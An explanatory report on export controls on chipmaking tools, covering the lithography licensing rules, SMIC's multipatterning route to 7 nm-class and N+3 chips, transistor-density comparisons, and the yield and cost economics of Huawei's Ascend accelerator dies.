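# How Stockpiled Chipmaking Tools and Yield Economics Limit Export Controls on AI Compute

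## What do the controls on chipmaking tools forbid, and what do they leave open?

Export controls on chipmaking tools require companies to get a government licence before shipping certain manufacturing machines, parts or software abroad. Firms based in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan build almost all of the advanced machines, and since 2019 these countries have used such rules to hold back China's production of advanced chips. The tool rules and the limits on exports of finished chips together make up the compute controls, which aim to limit a country's AI computing power.

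The export controls have never covered every chipmaking tool. The newest kind of lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns, has not gone to China. An older kind was sold there legally and in large numbers, and Chinese engineers now use it to make chips that Washington hoped to deny them. They can do so partly because of how factories make chips and partly because of how half a dozen legal texts are worded.

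### From wafer to AI chip

A chip begins as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Factories for advanced chips, which the industry calls fabs, use wafers 300 mm across and build the circuits up layer by layer. For each layer, one machine lays down a thin film and another coats it with a light-sensitive resist. A scanner projects a pattern onto the resist, an etching machine carves that pattern into the film below, and other tools clean the wafer and measure the result. Then the cycle starts again. A 7 nm-class logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, by the count of Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. (Names such as "7 nm" are labels for process generations. Engineers compare the generations by how many transistors fit in a given area, and no part of the chip need measure 7 nm.)

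The wavelength of a scanner's light limits how fine a pattern it can print in one exposure. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use 193 nm light and hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nm light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV scanners, and it also ships about 90 percent of immersion scanners. An immersion scanner can still produce very fine patterns if the fab splits a layer over several exposures, a technique called multipatterning. Each exposure then has to line up precisely with the one before. Much of the law depends on the accuracy of this alignment, which is called overlay and measured in nanometres.

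A finished wafer holds many copies of the same circuit. A saw cuts it into separate dies, and the yield is the share of dies that work. An AI accelerator, a chip that trains and runs AI models, needs one or more logic dies to do the arithmetic and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply them with data. A packaging plant joins these parts into one unit. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's leading maker of advanced logic dies, and its principal customer is Huawei, which designs the Ascend accelerators.

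### Why control the machines as well as the chips

Controls on chipmaking tools limit a country's ability to make the chips that it is barred from buying. The founding US text, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, created one control category for high-performance chips and another for the machines that make them. The bureau later explained in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that "indigenous production is another means to obtain" the same chips. Its stated concern is military, and it cites the use of AI in weapons design, faster battlefield decisions and mass surveillance.

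A smuggled scanner adds wafers every month for as long as it runs, while a smuggled accelerator adds only one accelerator. Chipmaking tools are also an unusually good target for controls because they account for 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost of an advanced fab, and five firms (three American, one Dutch, one Japanese) hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market, according to McGuire (2025), *Protecting the Foundation*, congressional testimony by a former White House official who worked on these policies.

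Critics argue that the controls push China to do without foreign tools. Companies that commented on the 2022 rule added that foreign suppliers would design American parts out of their products. Both points have some merit, but China was seeking to replace foreign tools years before any of these rules. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, documents a 2015 Chinese government roadmap that called for home-made immersion scanners before 2025 and EUV scanners before 2030. CSIS concludes that the controls increased China's desire for self-sufficiency, which does not mean they increased its ability to achieve it.

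### The rules in order

The controls began with EUV in July 2019, when the US government persuaded the Dutch government to cancel the licence under which ASML would have sent an EUV scanner to SMIC. The Dutch government still does not grant such a licence, a policy often called a ban, and no Chinese customer has ever received an EUV machine. In December 2020 the United States put SMIC on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The entry targeted equipment "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below, so SMIC could still buy machines that also serve older processes.

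The October 2022 rule went much further, and it had three working parts:

- It listed specific advanced tools that need a licence for any destination in China, from 7 October.
- It required a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter knows that the item will go to a Chinese fab making advanced chips. For logic, the threshold is the 14/16 nm generation or better.
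- From 12 October it barred "U.S. persons", meaning American citizens and firms among others, from servicing or helping to ship even foreign-made equipment for such fabs without a licence.

The bureau presumes it will deny licenses in all three cases, except for plants in China owned by American or allied companies, which it reviews individually. American toolmakers responded by stopping on-site and remote maintenance at the advanced Chinese fabs.

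None of that settled what ASML could sell. In January 2023, American, Dutch and Japanese officials met in Washington and reportedly agreed to restrict lithography tools above certain performance thresholds. The three governments have published no text, so the terms can only be inferred from what each did next. Japan widened its tool controls. That March, the Dutch government wrote to parliament that talks with international partners had shown a need for national controls on "the most advanced" immersion lithography and on some deposition tools.

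The resulting order appeared in the Dutch official gazette as the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), and it took effect on 1 September 2023. It requires a licence for any scanner with a light source below 193 nm, which takes in EUV. For scanners at 193 nm and above, it sets two tests that a machine must meet together. The smallest feature that the machine can resolve must be 45 nm or less, by the formula

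smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture,

and its overlay must be 1.50 nm or better. (Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers.) A lens that works in air cannot exceed an aperture of 1, so a dry 193 nm scanner never gets below about 48 nm and never meets the resolution test. An immersion scanner with an aperture of 1.35 reaches about 36 nm and always does. The resolution test therefore separates immersion machines from dry ones, and overlay sorts the immersion machines among themselves. The 1.50 nm line caught ASML's NXT:2000i and everything newer. It missed the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

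The United States restricted those two models on its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023, introduced a "0% de minimis" rule for a class of lithography tools. US law normally covers a foreign-made machine bound for China only if American content exceeds a quarter of its value, but under this rule a single American part is enough. After talks with US officials, ASML said in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the rule covered these mid-range immersion scanners only for "a limited number of advanced production facilities". ASML also disclosed that the Dutch government had just withdrawn part of a licence for two newer models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, so some of those had been licensed for shipment to China in 2023.

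After Dutch members of parliament asked what an American veto over Dutch exports meant for the country's sovereignty, the Dutch government took over the licensing. From 7 September 2024, the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) extended the licence requirement to immersion scanners with overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nm. ASML named the affected models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, and said that it would now apply to the Dutch government "rather than the US government". It called the shift a technical change with no effect on its financial outlook. The September 2024 rule therefore largely changed which government licensed the NXT:1980i, though many accounts treat it as the end of that scanner's export. The Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) states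 that officials judge each application case by case and that "this is not an export ban".

The latest big American step came on 2 December 2024. The bureau added more types of tools to the controls, controlled some HBM for the first time, and ruled that software keys (the codes that unlock a program or a machine's functions) need the same licence as whatever they unlock. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List. *Commerce significantly expands controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items* (2024), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that sixteen entries, seven of them already on the list, received a special mark. For these entities, the United States claims authority over foreign-made tools that contain even one chip from a plant with American equipment. The bureau presumes that every chip in the world comes from such a plant.

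It then exempted 33 allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, so the broadest claim of jurisdiction in the series does not apply to the two foreign countries whose tools matter most. ASML's scanners would stop going to the marked fabs only if the Dutch authorities reached a similar judgement. The Dutch widened their own list again from 1 April 2025, through a further order in the Staatscourant (2025).

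### Whole countries and named factories

Some of these rules attach to the machine and others to the buyer, and the difference explains most of what followed.

Under a country-wide rule, exporting a listed machine to anyone in China requires a licence, so the exporter needs to know only the model and its destination. EUV scanners, the NXT:2000i, and the NXT:2000i's successors fall under rules of this sort. A company- or factory-specific rule requires the exporter to also know who the buyer really is, what the fab makes, and whether the machine will stay there. Until September 2024, any controls on the NXT:1980i were buyer-specific.

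That suited Chinese buyers, because the NXT:1980i can print both 28 nm chips for cars and appliances and, with multipatterning, 7 nm-class chips for AI. A fab that declared itself a 28 nm plant could buy it. *Export Control Loopholes* (Ball, 2025), testimony by a former White House adviser on AI, reports that the Dutch still let some Chinese firms buy the model to make older chips, and that once in China the machines are stored or moved to advanced lines.

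A commenter on the 2022 rule warned that Chinese foundries might resell whole production lines to military suppliers. The bureau replied that moving a tool to a new user inside China already needs a licence, and that toolmakers usually have staff on site who would notice. But American staff had left the advanced fabs by then. And under the December 2024 rule, moving a tool from a warehouse to the fab the buyer originally intended it for does not count as a transfer, so a company can buy tools early and install them years later without asking permission again.

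The controls also miss some fabs because of corporate structure. McGuire lists new SMIC fabs in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin that are not on the Entity List, although SMIC is, and unlisted fabs with ties to Huawei that are often across the street from listed ones. Allied rules are looser. American firms may sell nothing to advanced Chinese fabs, but Dutch and Japanese firms may sell them less advanced tools and largely continue servicing the tools already there.

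McGuire helped design the US policy, and he, Ball, and Fedasiuk and Torres all want tighter rules, so they are not neutral when they describe "loopholes". The sales figures are harder to dismiss. McGuire reports a House committee's finding that between 2022 and 2024, ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese entities that American firms could not sell to, while their overall China revenue rose by half. Chinese firms bought about 90 immersion scanners from ASML in 2024 alone.

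The bureau kept the rules narrow to restrict advanced chips without disrupting ordinary trade, a method it called a "scalpel approach." That trade is large, and ASML sold more than $11 billion worth of equipment to China in 2024. A country-wide ban on all immersion scanners would have hit car-chip plants as well as AI-chip plants. Whether a ban would have been worth that harm is debatable, but without one, exporters had to guess how a machine would be used from the customer's description of its fab.

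### Fewer chips, dearer chips, worse chips

A tool control that does not stop production altogether can still hurt in three ways, and two lines of arithmetic keep them apart:

new computing power per month = wafers started × dies per wafer × yield × computing power per die

cost of a working die = cost of a wafer ÷ (dies per wafer × yield)

The first way is that a fab makes fewer chips. A scanner can make a limited number of exposures in a year, and multipatterning uses several where an EUV scanner would use one. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that a Chinese fab uses one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker. The extra steps also create more chances for a fatal flaw, which lowers yield and therefore the number of working chips.

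Low yield also raises the cost of each working die, because the cost of the wafer is spread over fewer good dies. Fedasiuk and Torres cite an estimate that SMIC's 5 nm-class process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20 percent. That would probably ruin a commercial foundry with EUV-equipped rivals. But a high price may change very little for a government-backed buyer that cannot legally get a better chip, so higher cost is the weakest of the three effects on its own.

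The controls' effect on chip quality grows over time, because a fab without EUV scanners gets stuck near one process generation while its competitors move on, even if it does everything right. McGuire put China's best AI chip in late 2025 at about 20 percent of the processing power of the best American one, and calculated from Huawei's and Nvidia's published roadmaps that the figure would fall to about 4 percent by the end of 2027. Roadmaps slip, and processing power is only one measure of a chip. Huawei can make up part of the difference by wiring many more of its chips together, but each extra chip needs more wafers, scanner hours and memory.

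## How can older lithography tools print 7 nm-class chips?

An immersion scanner cannot print the finest layers of a 7 nm-class chip in one exposure. Fabs instead print a coarser pattern and subdivide it, either with more exposures or with thin films grown along the edges of the first pattern. In 2023, SMIC's second-generation 7 nm process turned up in a Huawei phone. James, an analyst at the chip-teardown firm TechInsights, then noted in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that TSMC and Intel had also made 7 nm products without EUV. Those two companies have since moved to EUV, but SMIC cannot, so it has to keep subdividing patterns.

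### One exposure

The Dutch order sorts scanners with a special case of the formula that governs all optical lithography:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next. The half-pitch is half of that, which is also the width of a line when lines and gaps are equally wide. In ASML's formula *CD = k1 • λ / NA*, the factor k1 depends on how well the fab arranges the illumination, the mask and the resist, but diffraction prevents it from going below 0.25. A mask of regular lines splits the light into several beams, which spread further apart as the lines get closer, and the lens must catch at least two of them to form an image. The pitch is smallest when the two beams pass through opposite edges of the lens, where it equals half the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture.

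The resolution limit for an immersion scanner is the 36 nm from the Dutch test (0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35). Fabs cannot run production right at that limit. ASML's product page *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* lists a resolution of 38 nm for this recent member of the NXT:1980 family, which means a k1 of about 0.27. Lines from a single exposure therefore repeat every 76 nm at best.

An EUV scanner has a much smaller aperture than a DUV immersion scanner, 0.33 on standard machines, but its light has a wavelength fourteen times shorter. The smallest half-pitch it can print is about 10 nm, or a 20 nm pitch. The newest EUV machines have an aperture of 0.55, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, which lowers the limit to near 6 nm. TSMC can therefore print in one EUV exposure patterns that SMIC needs several DUV exposures to make. N3E, one of TSMC's 3 nm-class processes, uses up to 19 EUV layers and no EUV double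 patterning, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution*.

The formula limits how closely lines can be spaced, but not how thin each line can be. A fab can overexpose or trim a line to a width of 20 nm, but the next line from the same exposure must still be 76 nm away. The gap between them has room for one more line, or for three if all the lines are thin enough.

### Exposing the layer again

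The direct way to fill the space between printed lines is a second exposure, a method called litho-etch-litho-etch, or LELE. The fab splits the layer's pattern between two masks, exposes the first, and etches that pattern into a hard film. It then strips the resist, applies a new coat, exposes the second mask with its lines shifted by half a pitch, and etches again. The two patterns, each with a 76 nm pitch, combine into one with a 38 nm pitch. Each layer made this way needs an extra mask, exposure and etch, plus the coating, cleaning and measuring in between. A third round would in principle reduce the pitch to about 25 nm.

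The second pattern has to land exactly between the lines of the first. With lines 20 nm wide at a 40 nm pitch, a second exposure that lands 2.5 nm to one side shrinks the gap on one side of each line from 20 nm to 17.5 nm and widens the other to 22.5 nm. Wires that are closer together are more likely to short, and they slow each other's signals.

An overlay error of 2.5 nm is realistic because ASML lists that figure for the NXT:1980Fi when two different machines print the two patterns. The 1.50 and 2.40 nm limits in the Dutch orders are not directly comparable because they apply to wafers that stay on one machine. Raaijmakers reports in *ASML reduces DUV overlay error to 1 nanometer* that overlay error fell from 3 nm on the NXT:1950i to 1.4 nm on the NXT:2000i and 1 nm on the NXT:2050i. All these scanners have roughly the same resolution, but the newer ones align successive patterns more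 accurately.

LELE gives chip designers a fair amount of freedom because a mask can carry lines of different widths and spacings, as long as no two shapes on it are too close together. But if three shapes are all too close to one another, two masks aren't enough to separate them, so the designer has to move one or the fab has to add a third mask.

### Letting a film set the spacing

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids much of the overlay problem, because a single exposure defines all the lines. To get from 76 nm to 38 nm:

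1. The scanner prints lines at a 76 nm pitch, and an etch trims them to 19 nm wide. These lines are temporary, and engineers call them mandrels.
2. A deposition tool coats everything, tops and sides alike, with a film 19 nm thick.
3. An etch that cuts straight down removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it standing against the sides of the mandrels. The upright strips are called spacers.
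4. Another etch removes the mandrels. Each has left two spacers behind, and the spacers stand 38 nm apart, centre to centre.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats the spacer step. The fab makes the films thinner and uses the first set of spacers as mandrels for a second set, which halves the 38 nm pitch to 19 nm. That is the limit for SAQP on an immersion scanner, according to lithography analyst Fred Chen in *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*. Deposition and etching machines do most of the added work. The gaps now depend mainly on film thickness, which a deposition tool controls far more precisely than a scanner positions a pattern. Errors in mandrel width still produce lines or gaps that alternate between slightly different sizes.

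Only the lines are self-aligned, though. Spacers form closed loops around their mandrels, but a circuit needs separate segments that end in particular places. The fab therefore has to cut the loops with further masks, and the overlay of those masks matters. A cut centred on one line of a dense pattern can shift by about a quarter of the pitch in either direction before it leaves part of the line uncut or cuts into the next one. That margin is 9.5 nm at a 38 nm pitch, about 8 nm at 32.5 nm and less than 5 nm at 19 nm. Errors in the size of the cut and the position of the line also use up this margin.

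Many cuts also sit too close together for one exposure, so the fab must split them across several masks. Chen counts up to five masks for one SAQP layer: one for the mandrels and up to four for cuts and blocks. Fabs can widen the margin for error by making neighbouring lines from different materials, so that etching one leaves the other intact. By simple geometry this triples the margin, but each material then needs its own cut masks.

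SAQP also restricts designers more than LELE does. Its lines run in one direction, come in only a few widths, and naturally form groups of two pairs. Chen adds that each row of circuits needs an odd number of signal lines between its two power rails to keep the mask count down.

SMIC appears to be looking for a way around this. A patent application it filed in China in October 2024 combines both methods in one layer, with SAQP zones at pitches down to 24 nm and LELE zones at 38 nm or more. By Chen's count, the combination still needs five masks, because three of them work in both zones. The application is evidence of what SMIC is working on, but it doesn't show that the company can make such a layer in volume.

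### What the teardowns found

SMIC's third-generation process, N+3, reached the market in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. TechInsights confirmed that the chip uses N+3 (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025). Some months earlier, an analyst quoted in LaPedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* believed that SMIC's successor to N+2 was still on a pilot line. A Huawei laptop chip rumoured to use the new process had turned out to use N+2.

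The most detailed public measurements come from *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The team imaged thin slices of the N+3 chip with an electron microscope, then did the same with a MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6, a 7 nm-class process that uses EUV. The table compares N+3's pitches with the 76 nm limit.

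| Layer on N+3 | Pitch | Lines needed from each printed line |
|---|---|---|
| Fins (the transistor channels) | about 32 nm | four |
| Gates | 57 nm | two |
| M0, the lowest metal layer | 32.5 nm | four |
| M1 | 38 nm | two |
| M2 | 40 nm | two |
| M3 | 44 nm | two |
| M4 to M6 | 80–82 nm | one |

The last column is calculated, and it matches the cross-sections wherever Ahmad and Wagner assigned a method. They traced the fins to a mandrel pattern at 128 nm, which the fab split in four. The M0 wires alternate between widths of about 21.5 and 24 nm, the kind of variation that two rounds of spacers leave. M1 has a pitch of 38 nm, the tightest that doubling allows.

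SMIC's M0 pitch is tighter than the 36 nm on Intel's Panther Lake processors, but the Intel 18A process used to make them is still much more advanced. M0 wires only connect transistors inside a single cell, the small standard block from which designers build logic. Intel has also moved its power wiring to the back of the wafer, so it has less need to pack wires tightly on the front.

Finer lines account for only part of N+3's density. SMIC uses two fins per transistor, where early FinFET processes used three or four. It places the gate contact directly above the working part of the transistor, which N6 does not do, and separates neighbouring cells with one narrow break instead of the two used in older processes. The resulting cell is 228 nm high, compared with 240 nm on N6 and 252 nm on N+2. With its tighter gate pitch as well, an N+3 cell takes up about 18 percent less area than an N+2 cell.

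Performance has not kept up with density. Ahmad and Wagner report that one of Apple's low-power cores does 20 percent more integer work than the fastest core in Huawei's Kirin 9030 while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. Apple's chips are made on newer TSMC processes, but Huawei's core designs are also a few generations behind, so the process explains only some of the gap.

TechInsights is more pessimistic about manufacturing. Its analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy, quoted in 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*, expects "significant yield challenges" from the tight metal pitch. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts that N+3 will not be viable for AI accelerators, whose dies are much larger than a phone processor's.

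### Why the density figures disagree

Ahmad and Wagner put N+3 at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, while Huawei says 155 million for what is nearly the same thing. The two figures use different formulas. The usual one, which Intel's Mark Bohr promoted, takes a weighted average of two common circuits. One is a small logic gate with four transistors in a width of three gate pitches. The other is a flip-flop, which stores one bit and has 32 transistors in a width of 19 gate pitches. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* works it through as

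density = (0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 32/19) ÷ (gate pitch × cell height)

The bracketed term comes to 1.47. N+3 has a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 228 nm, which multiply to 12,996 square nanometres. Dividing the bracketed term by that area gives 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre.

Huawei's figure of 155 million transistors per square millimetre comes from *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*, a paper by the head of its chip business (He, 2026). The paper's formula has 2 in the numerator where the usual formula has 1.47. Applied to the dimensions that Ahmad and Wagner measured, it gives 154 million, so Huawei's figure is consistent with their measurements. Comparing Huawei's 155 million with the usual 137.6 million for TSMC's N5 would wrongly suggest that SMIC has overtaken a 5 nm process, because N5 would score about 187 million on Huawei's formula.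 The paper also notes that the circuits in a Kirin chip fill only 68 percent of the area, so neither formula gives the density of a whole chip.

| Process | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density (million per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7 | 57 nm | 240 nm | 90.6 |
| TSMC N6 | 57 nm | 240 nm | 107.7 |
| SMIC N+3 | 57 nm | 228 nm | 113.4 |
| TSMC N5 | 51 nm | 210 nm | 137.6 |
| TSMC N3P | – | – | about 224 |

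N7 and N6 have the same dimensions, except that the breaks between cells take up twice as much room on N7. The N3P figure is less certain than the others. Angstronomics estimated 215 million transistors per square millimeter for N3E from the shrink of a whole processor core, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm update* reports that N3P is 4 percent denser. By these figures, N+3 has about four-fifths the density of N5 and half that of N3P.

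Other disagreements come from comparing density figures that were calculated differently or describe different kinds of cell. An often-quoted 171 million transistors per square millimetre for N5 came from multiplying N7's density by TSMC's claimed improvement, which TSMC had measured on a processor core that it could lay out in various ways. N5's faster three-fin cells reach only 92.3 million, close to the average density of Nvidia's H100, so an accelerator's density may be far below its process's headline figure. Measurement error matters less than these differences, since a 1 nm mistake in N+3's gate pitch would change the result by about 2 million.

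TechInsights shares its density figures only with subscribers, but it has said publicly that N+3 is "significantly less scaled" than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes, which is consistent with the table.

### How far the method can go

SMIC has not announced a successor to N+3. "N+4" and "N+5" are Ahmad and Wagner's projections of what its next process nodes would have to look like.

The N+4 that Ahmad and Wagner describe would have a gate pitch of 54 nm and a cell height of 198 nm, giving 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, which would match N5. The shorter cell would have four M0 wires between its power rails instead of N+3's five, and a narrower gap between its two types of transistor. Much of the difficulty is in the metal layers above. N+3 has three M1 lines for every two gates, so its 57 nm gate pitch gives an M1 pitch of 38 nm. Double patterning can't print M1 lines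 any closer together than that, and a 54 nm gate pitch would require an M1 pitch of 36 nm, so M1 would need quadruple patterning. M2 would also need it, because its pitch would have to shrink to about 35 nm to keep the same number of wires per cell. Quadruple patterning would add cut masks for both layers. SMIC could instead run one M1 line per gate at 54 nm, which double patterning can easily print, but this would leave less room for wiring. Ahmad and Wagner consider each step plausible by itself but the combination harder than the move from N+2 to N+3.

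N+5 would need a bigger change, moving power wiring and some of the transistor contacts to the back of the wafer. This would free wiring space on the front and allow a cell 170 nm high. SMIC would have to thin the wafer and align patterns on its two faces, which N+3 has not required. The projected density is 163.6 million transistors per square millimeter, well below N3P's. Shrinking the gate pitch further would help little, because 48 nm has been the practical limit even for fabs with EUV.

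More optimistic estimates assume the finer pitches that SAQP can reach in principle. Chen calculates that the 24 nm pitch in SMIC's patent application would allow a cell 156 nm high, within the range of TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm processes, and he has written elsewhere of possible paths past 300 million transistors per square millimetre. With the 53 nm gate pitch projected for N+5, that cell would give about 178 million. To reach 300 million at a gate pitch of 48 nm, the cell could be only about 102 nm high, less than half the height of N+3's. Thinner wires also have higher resistance, so a chip packed that tightly may run slowly. For a single layer of transistors made without EUV, the ceiling is likely to be between 140 and 180 million for the next several years.

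Huawei's LogicFolding method spreads a circuit over two stacked dies, bonded face to face, which shortens the wires between them. *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) calls that chip the method's first commercial test. The chip raises Huawei's density figure by about 55 percent, from 155 to 238 million, without a change in manufacturing process. But the new figure counts the transistors in both layers over the area of one. Each die averages 119 million, less than the previous single-layer chip, so stacking uses more wafer area per transistor. Ahmad and Wagner applied Huawei's counting method to AMD's MI450X accelerator and got 460 million, compared with the 295 million that Huawei plans for 2031.

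The first die photographs also raise doubts about how much logic Huawei has folded so far. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) describes a logic die and a memory die of about 121 mm² each, and cites a commentator who identifies them as N+3 and N+2. If that reading is right, the chip is closer to the stacked cache that AMD already sells than to a processor split across two layers. Either way, LogicFolding is not due to reach AI accelerators until around 2030, when He's roadmap brings it to Huawei's Ascend line with the Ascend 990. TrendForce reports the same date from the July 2026 revision of the paper.

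## What does a working chip cost when it is made this way, and who pays?

Multipatterning makes a wafer more expensive and leaves more defects that ruin chips. News reports mostly quote the wafer price, which they put at 40 to 50 percent above TSMC's. AI accelerators use some of the largest dies made, and for large dies the defects add far more to the cost of a working chip than the higher wafer price does.

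Both effects raise the cost of a working die, which is the wafer's cost divided by the number of good dies on it.

### Counting dies and flaws

For a round wafer of diameter d and a die of area A, the usual estimate is

dies per wafer = π(d/2)² ÷ A − πd ÷ √(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second subtracts the dies that would hang over the edge, which make up a larger share of the total when dies are large. A 300 mm wafer has enough area for 106 dies of 665 mm², but 26 of them would hang over the edge, leaving 80. The same wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 mm². Real counts are a little lower because fabs leave gaps between dies for the saw.

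The simplest yield model, the Poisson model, assumes that fatal flaws land on the wafer at random. The defect density, D0, is their average number per square centimetre. A die of A square centimetres then catches A × D0 flaws on average, and the chance that it catches none is

Y = exp(−A × D0)

At a defect density (D0) of 0.3 per square centimeter, a wafer has about 212 fatal flaws. A 665 mm² die has two on average, and only 14 percent of such dies have none.

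A fab with a defect density (D0) of 0.3 per square centimeter is already extremely clean. That is 212 flaws on a wafer the size of a dinner plate, or fewer than three for each of the 80 or more lithography rounds a 7 nm-class wafer goes through. Multipatterning adds rounds, so D0 rises even if SMIC runs each round as cleanly as TSMC does.

Real flaws also tend to bunch together. A scratch or a bad patch of film can put several on the same die, and since a dead die can't die twice, other dies escape. The usual correction is the negative binomial model:

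Y = (1 + A × D0 ÷ α)^(−α)

A small α means strong clustering, and a very large α brings back the Poisson result. Engineers often use values of 2 or 3.

### Why Huawei shrank its dies

The logic die of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator measures about 665 mm² (21.32 by 31.22 mm), according to Tom's Hardware. The 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, has two dies of that size in one package. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies because of yield. Many of the 910C's logic dies reportedly came from TSMC, while Huawei has to rely much more on SMIC for the 950.

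The table applies the formulas to both sizes, at a D0 of 0.3 and at 0.1, which is more typical of a mature process. The last column uses the clustered model with α = 3.

| Die | D0 (per cm²) | Dies per wafer | Poisson yield | Good dies | Good dies if flaws cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 665 mm² | 0.3 | 80 | 14% | 11 | 17 |
| 400 mm² | 0.3 | 143 | 30% | 43 | 52 |
| 665 mm² | 0.1 | 80 | 51% | 41 | 44 |
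| 400 mm² | 0.1 | 143 | 67% | 96 | 98 |

At the higher defect density, the smaller die gives four times as many good dies per wafer. This is partly because each die is smaller, but the wafer also yields 2.4 times as much working silicon by area. At the lower defect density, it yields only 1.4 times as much. Huawei therefore had a strong reason to shrink the die if it expected a high defect density, but a fairly weak one if it expected SMIC to match TSMC.

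Suppose that TSMC charges $10,000 for a 7 nm-class wafer (a round number for illustration) and that SMIC charges 50 percent more. At a D0 of 0.3, a good 665 mm² die from SMIC costs about $1,360 and a good 400 mm² die about $350. At a D0 of 0.1, they cost about $370 and $160. A premium of 40 percent instead of 50 would lower each of these costs by 7 percent. TSMC's customer would pay about $240 for the large die at a D0 of 0.1. The same die from SMIC at a D0 of 0.3 costs 5.6 times as much, with the wafer premium accounting for a factor of 1.5 and the higher defect density for 3.7.

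Shrinking the die reduces performance. Epoch AI says that SMIC makes the 950's logic dies on N+3, whose cells are about 18 percent smaller than N+2's. Two 400 mm² dies on N+3 can therefore fit about as much logic as 980 mm² on N+2, roughly three-quarters of what the 910C has.

In March 2026, TechInsights judged N+3 unfit for AI accelerators but said China might continue with the process for national pride. Two months later, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) argued that smaller dies joined by advanced packaging could bring "reasonable yields, large volumes, and commercial viability". These views are compatible if TechInsights' objection to N+3 applies only to large dies. Huawei has chosen smaller dies, and Epoch AI dates the start of mass production of the 950PR, the first version of Huawei's 950, to the first quarter of 2026.

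Splitting the logic over several dies moves some of the risk to the packaging plant. When a package fails, it takes good logic dies and good memory with it:

cost of a finished accelerator = (logic dies + memory + packaging) ÷ packaging yield

At a packaging yield of 80 percent, parts cost 25 percent more per working accelerator than they would if none failed, because the parts in failed packages are wasted. Epoch AI expects Huawei to get most of its planned performance gains through 2028 from larger dies, more dies per package or both, so each failure will cost more.

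### What anyone outside SMIC knows about its yields

The defect densities above are assumptions, because nobody outside SMIC and its customers has measured values. Asia Times noted in early 2024 that SMIC had never disclosed a yield for 7 nm or anything finer. Most public figures trace back to unnamed people quoted in the *Financial Times* or Reuters, or to stock analysts who talk to suppliers. Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* and TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) both repeat the same *Financial Times* story. LaPedus quotes Krish Sankar, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, and Sam Wang, a consultant who models yields.

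| Period | What the figure describes | Yield | Origin | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | SMIC 7 nm at launch | under 40% | TD Cowen, supply-chain checks | LaPedus |
| Early 2024 | SMIC 7 nm | under 50% | Analysts cited by Reuters | Asia Times |
| Early 2024 | SMIC 7 nm | under a third of TSMC's | Experts cited by the *Financial Times* | Asia Times |
| Early 2024 | Huawei's AI chips | 20% | *Financial Times*, looking back a year later | TrendForce |
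| February 2025 | Ascend 910C on N+2 | nearly 40% | Industry sources of the *Financial Times* | Tsai and Li |
| Mid-2025 | SMIC 7 nm | 60–70% | TD Cowen, supply-chain checks | LaPedus |
| Mid-2025 | SMIC "5.5 nm" pilot line | under 20% | TD Cowen | LaPedus |
| Mid-2025 | Three Huawei chips, 7 nm-class | 25–46% | Sam Wang's model | LaPedus |
| Mid-2025 | The same chips, 5 nm-class | 15–36% | Sam Wang's model | LaPedus |

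Every account shows N+2 yields rising, as expected after three years of production, but the reported levels are much harder to trust than the trend.

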